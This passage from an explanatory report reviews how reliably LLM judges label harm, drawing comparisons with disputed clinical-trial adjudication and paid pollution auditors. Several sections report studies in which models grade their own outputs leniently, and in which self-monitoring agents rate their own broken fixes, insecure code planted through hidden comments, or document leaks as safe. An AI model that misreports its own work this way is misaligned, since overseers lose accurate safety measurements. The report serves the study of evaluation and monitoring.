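The difference could also be due to chance. If ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, a difference this large between the US and the rest of the world would turn up in slightly fewer than 1 in 100 trials. But nobody had singled out the US in advance, and with 43 countries in the trial, an odd result could have appeared in many places. Brophy and Gelman (2025), in *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*, reanalysed PLATO with a model that lets the drug's effect vary from place to place. Their overall hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.10, so they think the benefit needed confirming in another trial.

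Later trials have not confirmed PLATO's result. Critics see this as a sign that the trial's data were wrong, while other cardiologists think that better stents and aftercare have left less for ticagrelor to improve. Eric Bates, who co-wrote the US guidelines that recommend the drug, holds the second view and wants the guidelines reconsidered. In an article carried by The Hospitalist, he still described Harrington and Wallentin as honest scientists "with the highest ethical standards."

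The US Justice Department opened an investigation into PLATO in October 2013 and closed it in August 2014 without joining Serebruany's lawsuit. The trial's leaders said this should remove any remaining doubts. A government spokesperson later told Doshi that "the allegations lacked sufficient merit" for the government to intervene. That counts against the accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show whether the heart attacks were graded correctly.

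### What the records can and cannot establish

Both disputes were about bias that blinding a committee can't prevent, because it comes from unreported events and uneven case files. In RECORD, bias could also have entered when the company removed information from the files before the outside reviewers saw them. A developer could introduce bias in the same way when it strips identifying details from transcripts before sending them to an outside grader.

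The available evidence doesn't prove that anyone used these opportunities in either trial, but a few documents could have resolved much of both disputes. For RECORD, someone independent of GSK could have compared the original files with the redacted ones, and checked the database against hospital records for a random sample of patients, including some with no reported event. For PLATO, an outside committee would have needed the case files exactly as the first committee received them, the hospitals' own records, and a list of every suspected event with both verdicts. Serebruany and colleagues got the verdicts but not the committee's correspondence or most of the hospital records. Duke's unanswered queries suggest that an auditor should collect such documents while a trial is still running.

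These cases can't show how often companies bias the evidence. Researchers examined RECORD and PLATO this closely because the drugs were valuable and the results were already in dispute, not at random. Most trials never receive this much scrutiny, and some of the discrepancies in PLATO, such as wrong dates of death, might turn up in any trial of 18,000 people. Auditors would have to check randomly chosen trials to estimate how common the problem is.

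## LLM judges tested against human harm labels

Researchers check an LLM judge by having people and the judge label the same sample of transcripts, then reporting how often the labels match. Duke's physicians checked a committee's verdicts in much the same way, by judging the same events again. Published results for LLM judges range from close agreement to little better than guessing, partly because the samples were very different.

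### Studies that found good agreement

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges, an unusually large number, against human labels. They used 534 examples, most of them replies that might contain something undesirable, such as harmful advice or malicious code. One person labelled every example, and about half contained the fault being checked for. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters closely matched that person's labels. The researchers had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful or illegal. An evaluator whose judge has such a filter could get no verdict on the worst transcripts.

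One of the strongest results comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models, with each request in five forms, including a Chinese translation and a mixture of Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and one person labelled 185 of them without seeing its verdicts. Agreement between the judge and the human on whether a reply gave usable harmful content had a kappa of 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixture. The researchers deliberately put extra unsafe replies into the human-labelled sample. In the full test, the judge called about 8% to 13% of replies unsafe, depending on the form of the request. A simple keyword detector flagged fewer than 1% of replies and missed most of the unsafe ones.

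*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on each of 20 kinds of harm, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe. Three people scored 80 samples the same way. Average agreement (kappa) between a judge and a person was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between two people. The 80 samples were balanced across types of failure, whereas most scores in the full test were low.

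The judges agreed with people more than the people agreed with one another, possibly because the judges were closer to the average view than a typical annotator was. For example, if two people each label 90% of transcripts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 82%, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. One unusual annotator could also produce this result, since that person's labels would affect two of the three human pairs but only a third of the pairs between a judge and a person.

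Several other papers report good agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which had two native speakers label each example, found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *DailySafe* (2026), *Safety for Whom?* (2026) and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared harmful replies across languages.

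| Study | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement on the safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 conversations, drawn at random | 89.7% |
| *Safety for Whom?* | GPT-4.1 | 225 replies, three people | 93.8% |
| *Scenes as an Attack Surface* | GPT-4o-mini | 50 replies, three people | 94% |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | Majority vote of three open models | 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies per language | About 94% |

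### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of jailbreaks and got much worse results. The researchers tried five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. People labelled only the replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. Each hired labeller first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers later rechecked 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

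People labeled 1,437 of these 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. When the researchers sent the requests undisguised, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the replies from a Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a reply counted as harmful wouldn't have helped much. A useful judge should nearly always score a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, but on the Llama replies, a judge called JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

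Agreement between judges also did not show that they were right. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% when the other three were all wrong, so the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

However, the title makes the judges sound worse than they are, because the screening removed the easy cases. Suppose a test produces 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 suspicious replies, 220 of which are harmful. A judge that flags every suspicious reply is right about 9,220 of the 10,000 replies, or 92%. On a sample of suspicious replies that is half harmful, the same judge is right only 50% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the 50% is a better warning of the error in the judge's harm rate, which it would report as 10% when the true rate is 2.2%.

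The study shows that a judge can do well in its original validation and badly on a different set of transcripts. It doesn't show that every LLM judge is close to guessing, because the four judges were specialised safety classifiers, most of them small and fairly old, and none was a leading general model such as the one Zhou and colleagues used.

False alarms like these raise the measured success of attacks. Tests that make many attempts at each request are especially vulnerable because they usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one reply. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

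That correction could only lower the rates, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had judged harmless. The study therefore can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

### A panel that was rarely unanimous

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three open models as judges to test a patch meant to restore safety to modified models. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 judgements. The largest and smallest judges agreed 36.2% of the time, less than the 50% expected from coin flips, so random mistakes alone can't explain their disagreement. One judge probably leaned towards "harmful" where the other leaned towards "safe".

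These judgements covered general knowledge and needless refusals as well as harm, and the judges were unanimous less often on open-ended safety and hacking questions than on multiple-choice ones. By majority vote, the small modified Llama models had an average unsafe rate of about 49% in the safety tests. No people labelled the replies, so the study can't show which judge was right, or whether the majority was. In one example, the majority recorded a successful attack even though the reply began by apologising and declining to help.

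The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusion. When Han and Takahashi used one judge's labels instead of the majority's, the patch could appear to make some groups of models less safe instead of safer.

Two smaller studies also had discouraging results. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small LLM judge graded 54 replies that the author had already labelled. Only seven broke the rules, so labelling every reply "compliant" would have been about 87% accurate. On most questions, the judge did about as well as always giving the most common answer would have, even though its instructions described the expected behaviour in each case. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three large models' harm ratings with people's and found low to moderate agreement.

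### Why good validation results may not carry over

Many validation samples are too small to measure agreement precisely. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, the judge matched the majority of three people on 47 of 50 replies, but its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. People counted 39 attacks as successful and the judge counted 36, so all three mismatches must have been replies that people flagged and the judge passed. Li and colleagues have 1,600 pairs of scores for each judge and person, but these come from only 80 samples, and many of the scores were probably easy to assign, such as the environmental-harm score for a reply about kidnapping.

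Adding harmful transcripts to a small sample makes the judge's flags look more trustworthy than they will be in use. Suppose a judge is right about 94% of harmful replies and 94% of harmless ones, roughly the agreement reported in *When Safety Speaks a Language*. In a sample that is half harmful, 94% of the judge's flags will be correct. In a test where only 5% of replies are harmful, the judge will flag 10.4% of replies, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

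The kappa of 0.86 in Zhou and colleagues would probably also be lower in ordinary use. If half of the 185 replies were unsafe, and the judge was equally good at recognising safe and unsafe ones, its kappa would fall to 0.69 in a test where 10% of the replies were unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade 250 replies, without adding unsafe ones, and its kappa with the Claude judge was 0.67. The two judges found similar harm rates, flagging 21 and 19 replies, but their overall agreement of 95.2% means they both flagged only 14 of the 26 replies that either one flagged.

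Researchers can also make agreement look better by adjusting the scoring after they see the human labels. In *Safety for Whom?*, a judge scored whether replies showed an understanding of the danger. The researchers chose 3 as the passing score partly because it gave a pass rate of 62.7%, close to the human raters' 66.2%, whereas a passing score of 4 would have given 56.9%. That is a reasonable way to set a cut-off, but it means the similar pass rates are not evidence that the judge will do as well on new replies.

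In *DailySafe*, people reviewed each disagreement between the judge and the human labels before the researchers calculated the final figures. This can correct careless human labels. But if reviewers check disagreements more closely than matches, they will mostly find corrections that raise agreement, and errors shared by the judge and the first reader will remain.

The transcripts a judge grades in use may also differ from those it was validated on. Fiedler's exam judges were less accurate on some models' answers than on others', and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes testing models on the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This would make the labels more reliable, but it could remove subtle harms that are harder for judges to label, and the harm rate would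 then cover only obvious ones.

### Judges that use their own definition of harm

Even a judge that agrees well with people may not be following the rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this by changing the definition of "unsafe" and checking whether 13 judges changed their verdicts. Most of the tests used requests rather than replies, in five languages. Professional annotators had labelled the requests by topic and severity, and those labels determined the right verdict under each new definition.

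The researchers first removed the safety policy from the instructions. The judges were about as accurate without it, presumably because their training had already taught them something similar. The researchers then tried two unusual policies. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

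The judges could follow strange rules in other settings. When the policy made ball sports the only unsafe topic, most judges sorted sports-related examples perfectly. But the Claude models and a small Cohere model got 15% to 45% wrong on requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense, which this policy allowed. The judges made more than twice as many of the required changes when the labels "safe" and "unsafe" were replaced with "1" and "2" and every mention of safety was removed. They had evidently understood the policies, so they most likely failed to apply them because of their trained idea of safety.

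Suppose an evaluator adopts a stricter policy that should raise a model's harm rate from 10% to 25%. If the judge changes only a third of the verdicts it should, it will report 15%. Validation under the old policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge and the human labellers agreed about that policy. Zhang found the opposite problem, in which rewording a judge's instructions changed the harm rate even though the definition of harm stayed the same.

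Alloula and colleagues found that judges do use new information when they don't already have a strong view. Explaining recent slang and events to the judges raised their average score by about a tenth on requests that mentioned that slang or those events. The judges that adapted best to new policies weren't necessarily the most accurate under the standard policy, so an evaluator with an unusual policy can't choose a judge by its agreement with people on an ordinary benchmark.

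### Tests with known answers

Another way to test a judge is to edit a transcript so that the right verdict is known in advance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for this, released by RAND, a US research organisation. The software can rewrite a reply so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should change the judge's verdict. It can also change only the wording, length or layout, which should leave the verdict the same. A second model checks most of the edits, and a person can correct or reject them.

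Dev and colleagues tested four LLM judges on four datasets: two collections of harmful requests, a set of student essays, and a test of AI agents. No judge was reliable on all four. On one of the harm collections and on the essays, changing the layout caused more errors than changing the wording. Two equally harmful models could therefore get different harm rates because they format their replies differently.

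For the agent test, the researchers planted violations in 16 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of them, and the other three judges caught 14 each. The researchers also edited 16 transcripts to follow the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 of these, and the other judges passed 15 each. These samples are too small to rank the judges, since a judge that catches 11 of 16 violations could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 86%.

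Known-answer tests still need human work. People had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the model that wrote them had safety restrictions. The planted violations may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents commit on their own.

### Disagreement by criterion and type of harm

Judges agree much more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. One set of replies concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The study had no human labels, so it measures only whether the judges agreed with each other. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English replies,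 with raw agreement in brackets.

| Question for the judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

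The judges agreed best on whether a reply about violence was a refusal, which is usually obvious from the text. They agreed no more than chance would predict on whether regulated advice was safe. The pattern was similar in the other five languages, where alpha for safety stayed just below zero for regulated advice and ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for violence.

Much of the disagreement about advice seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice replies unsafe on the grounds that an LLM shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more lenient. So the harm rate for a financial assistant could be very high or close to zero, depending on the judge.

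The judges were also inconsistent about what a reply left out. The Gemini judge called one reply with no warnings safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, citing the missing warnings only for the Hindi version. The researchers found that this judge was better at noticing appropriate content than at noticing omissions. A rubric that lists the required warnings might help, but only if the judge follows it.

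### When people disagree about harm

Validation usually treats the human label as the truth, but human labellers often disagree with each other. Some disagreements come from carelessness, which better training or a second reading can reduce. Care can't resolve other disagreements, because the labellers have different ideas of what a model should do. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol, which would be unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries and ordinary elsewhere. Similarly, a detailed account of violence may be necessary in journalism but against the rules of a general chatbot.

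The studies above don't share a definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a reply counts as harmful if it is an attempt to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A reply that gives some relevant information with heavy caveats also counts. Zhou and colleagues ask whether the reply provides harmful content that someone could use. A reply containing malicious code that doesn't run would be harmful by the first definition and probably safe by the second. A judge giving the same verdicts could therefore agree perfectly with one study's labellers and poorly with the other's.

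Researchers usually combine annotators' labels by majority vote, which hides how much the annotators disagreed. *Safety for Whom?* excluded five of its 225 replies from one score because the three annotators had each chosen a different label. This makes the score easier to calculate but removes the replies on which people disagreed most.

*Scenes as an Attack Surface* reports that 78% of attacks succeeded by majority vote of three annotators, but the rate depends on the voting rule. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 94% of the 50 replies, so the three must have split on seven or eight. An evaluator who counted an attack as successful if any one annotator thought so would report a success rate 14 to 16 percentage points higher than one who required all three to agree that it succeeded, using the same replies and human labels.

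## Models grading their own outputs

A developer that needs an LLM judge can usually use its own model, which is already capable enough. That judge may then grade its own transcripts or those of a sister model in the same family (a series of models built by one company). Three effects could make it too lenient. Self-preference is a tendency to rate its own text more favourably than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards text from sister models. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as something the model has just done.

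These effects need different remedies. Switching to a sister model as the judge should remove self-preference but not family preference. Moving the transcript into a new conversation should remove self-attribution bias, but the judge may still favour the text. Most research on self-preference and family preference is about answer quality, and much less is about harm.

### Biased judges and better answers

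A model's preference for its own answers doesn't by itself show bias, because those answers may be better. Suppose a model compares its answers with a weaker model's and picks its own 80 times out of 100. That rate is no sign of bias if its answers were better 80 times, but if they were better only 60 times, at least 20 of its wins were undeserved.

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries, and linked this ability to a preference for them. Later studies tried to separate bias from skill with tasks that have known answers, such as maths problems. They counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this count overstates the bias. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at judging solutions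 to it, so it may choose wrong answers no matter which model wrote them.

### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

To test this, they collected questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a second model had answered correctly. They showed the judge both answers and recorded the probability that it would vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for that answer. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. For tasks without a single right answer, such as translation, other LLMs decided which answer was worse.

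On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35.2% of the time, so it had almost no self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' 42.7% of the time, a self-preference of 19.3 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this method to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries just under half the time, but for other models' inferior summaries about two thirds of the time. These two rates come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and another LLM decided which ones were inferior.

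The 89.6% reduction is an average, and the judges varied widely. In some cases the reduction was more than 100%, because the judge voted for other models' mistakes more often than for its own. In the average, these cases offset judges such as Qwen 2.5 72B, which kept between 31% and 40% of its apparent bias on maths, coding and MMLU. Larger models tended to keep more of their apparent bias, which is worrying because evaluators usually want the most capable judge available.

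### Comparing a judge with outside judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer the same and changed the judge. They took eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had each one answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst. The answers were in random order and had no names attached. For each answer, the researchers calculated

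bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the outside judges did. Because the model and the judges ranked the same answer, good writing alone doesn't make a model look biased.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, at 2.94 places. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B was the least biased, at 0.32 places. Its answers were the weakest of the eight, and it ranked them above a competitor's only 19% of the time, so a simple count of wins would have missed its bias.

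The measure can't register a large bias when a model's answers are very good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the outside judges also ranked them second on average. Its measured bias could therefore hardly have been more than one place, and it was 0.97. This result can't show how strongly Opus would favour its own answers if they were worse.

The bias appeared even though the main test hid the models' names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, or about 8%. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Deleting names from transcripts may still help with human graders, as blinding does in medicine, but it is weak protection against self-preference in an LLM judge.

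Removing the rubric also made little difference. In a separate test with 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and these scores sometimes conflicted with the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers, probably because it is a strict scorer in general. Harm labels resemble scores more than ranks, so a researcher looking for self-preference in them has to allow for how strict each judge is in general.

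### Whether the two results conflict

One study found that most apparent self-preference disappears under a better test, while the other found a clear bias in every judge it tested. Both results can hold because the two methods treat shared mistakes differently.

Suppose a judge and one other model both wrongly answer that a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the judge votes for both wrong answers equally often, Roytburg and colleagues' method measures zero self-preference. If the judge ranks its own answer second while better-informed judges rank it sixth, Ansari and colleagues' method measures a bias of about four places. The first method tests whether the judge favours an answer because of who wrote it, while the second also picks up any mistake or taste that affects both the judge's writing and its grading.

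The studies also used different models and questions. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models and looked only at cases where the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on all their answers, but had no doctors' verdicts to show which judge was right. In some cases, a judge may have ranked its own answer highly because that answer was correct and the outside judges missed this.

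For a harm rate, the broader measure is more relevant. If a model's training has left it poor at recognizing dangerous chemistry questions, it may give a dangerous answer and then grade it as harmless. The harm rate will then be too low, even if the judge would have been just as lenient with another model's answer. But the remedy depends on the cause. A judge from another company should help with self-preference, but if the transcripts are too difficult for the judge, it needs to be replaced with a more capable one or with people.

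Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality between answers. They had two LLMs score answers out of 10, then paired those whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer from a pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include its answers. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased, and were sometimes more biased. Asking a judge to compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

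Some of these pairs were probably less equal in quality than intended, because the two models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points. Human experts agreed with the method about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equally good, although the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for them.

### Judges from the same family

An evaluator might use another model from the same family as the judge to avoid self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough, using four families of open models. No judge graded its own text. Judges from all four families compared the same pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

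The study measured family preference by comparing the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make strong families look biased, since a strong family's judge will often vote for that family's answers because they are better.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious method |
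|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |

Qwen and Yi both gave their own family an extra 7.6 points. Counting how often each judge picked its own family's answers makes Qwen seem very biased and Yi seem fair. Yi's preference was hidden because its answers were weaker, so they won only about half the time even with the extra points.

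Familiar wording may explain much of why judges favour text from their own model family. On average, each token in that text was about twice as predictable to them as in other families' text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove it was the cause. Adjusting for people's opinions of the answers hardly changed the estimate, which makes it less likely that judges favoured those answers just because they were better. This human check was rough, however, because two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

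The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Treating these pairs as ties stops a judge from favouring a family just because of its answer's position, but it could hide some real family preference. These were fairly old models judging quality, so the result may not carry over to current models labelling harm.

Ansari and colleagues found a similar family effect of 1.27 places in newer models, but their figure includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate how much a judge favours other models from its family.

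### Actions that a model has just taken

Some evaluators and developers have an agent check its own work, for example by asking it at the end of a task whether it did anything risky. A follow-up question is easy to add and can take less compute than grading the transcript in a new conversation, because the model has already processed the text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking its own work changes a model's verdicts on harm and correctness.

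The researchers showed ten models the same kinds of action in different layouts. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating. In a second layout, the action appeared in the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model took the action and rated it in a single reply. They also varied whether the model had produced the action itself or they had inserted one from elsewhere.

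In one test, GPT-5 fixed software bugs and rated whether its fixes worked. At baseline, it rated a random working fix above a random broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared in its earlier message and 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The model mostly raised its ratings of broken fixes, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

The effects on harm ratings could be larger. In one test, the researchers used hidden comments in software to tell the model to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where it obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Extreme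 changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. Average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or no author. The turn in which the action appeared mattered much more, so removing a statement of authorship from the instructions wouldn't fix the problem. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably fix it either.

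The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's bug fixes, it told working fixes from broken ones 99% of the time, even when the conversation presented the fixes as its own. A developer could therefore test a self-checking model on other models' transcripts, get excellent results, and later find that the model misses its own mistakes.

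There were exceptions. In some computer-use scenarios, models became more lenient about actions they hadn't produced. But when the conversation presented someone else's essay about an ethical dilemma as the model's own, seven of the ten models became harsher on average. The average changes ranged from 0.74 points more lenient to 2.42 points harsher on a 10-point scale.

Evaluators can avoid most self-attribution bias by placing the whole transcript in a user message in a new conversation. LLM judges normally receive stored transcripts this way, so the bias mainly affects agents that monitor themselves. It could also affect an ordinary judge if the grading software loads the transcript as the judge's own conversation history.

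### Tests on harm labels

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) checked whether LLM judges favor models from their own family in a test of child safety. Seven models were given 500 risky prompts, and a panel of three LLM judges decided whether each reply was acceptable. The judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested. Opus's score counted for 70% of the verdict because that weighting agreed best with human labels.

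The researchers first compared the failure rates that each judge gave to different models, and saw no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family. But the same kind of comparison made Yi look fair. The panel failed 58% of GPT-5.4's replies and 7% of Opus's, so GPT-5.4 could have wrongly passed many of its own bad replies and still given itself a much higher failure rate than Opus.

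The second analysis did find a bias. It used a regression to estimate how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable replies, then checked whether judges were more lenient with models from their own family than those two factors would predict. Across 7,489 verdicts, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the model came from the same family (coefficient −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). A judge with this bias would fail about 23% of a model's replies if outside judges would fail 30%, and about 7% if they would fail 10%.

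The tiny p-value may make this finding look more certain than it is. The estimate comes from only three judges, and one of them could account for most of the effect. The same 500 prompts also recur many times across the verdicts, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for that. Because the regression doesn't use human labels, it can't show whether the judges were too lenient with their own family or too harsh with the others.

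The bias apparently didn't change the main ranking. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the panel, Opus 4.6 still had a fairly low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a high one. A bias of a few points matters less when ranking models this far apart than when checking whether a developer has kept its promise to hold its harm rate below a fixed limit.

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, tested for self-preference in GPT-4o-mini, which had judged whether replies from eight models acting as mental health counsellors were harmful. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the replies again. They reasoned that self-preference would make the two judges agree more often about OpenAI's model, GPT-3.5, than about the others. The judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers concluded that there was no self-preference.

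This test could easily have missed a bias, because agreement doesn't show which judge was more lenient. Suppose the OpenAI judge flags 30% of GPT-3.5's replies and 40% of Gemini's, while the Google judge flags 40% of GPT-3.5's and 30% of Gemini's. Each judge favours its own family, but they could still agree on 60% of each model's replies. If only the OpenAI judge were biased, its leniency towards GPT-3.5 might even lower the agreement about that model. To reveal such biases, the researchers would have needed to report how many of each model's replies each judge flagged. Testing more replies wouldn't have helped without those counts.

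*MHSafeEval* also had only one OpenAI model among the counsellors, and it was not the judge, so the test measured the judge's preference for its model family rather than for its own outputs. Three of the eight counsellors had at most 66 replies each. Across all eight, agreement between the judges ranged from 41% to 62%, which suggests that the choice of judge greatly affected the labels, whether or not family preference played a part.

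A better test would need many transcripts if harm were rare. Suppose outside judges would find harm in 5% of a model's transcripts. A judge from the model's own family, with a bias as large as the one in *CAREBench*, would find it in about 3.6%. If the two kinds of judge graded separate random samples, researchers would need about 3,200 transcripts in each sample for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if both kinds graded the same transcripts. Both kinds of judge would also have to grade another company's model, because a gap on one model could just mean that one judge was stricter.

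## Assessors chosen and paid by those they assess

A developer can avoid its own model's biases by hiring an outside assessor, but the assessor then depends on the developer for its fee and perhaps its next contract. GSK, for example, paid for the re-evaluation of its RECORD trial. Researchers have studied this kind of dependence in pollution control, medicine and accounting. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed who chose and paid the assessors and then checked their reports against separate measurements.

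### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, auditing teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

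These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

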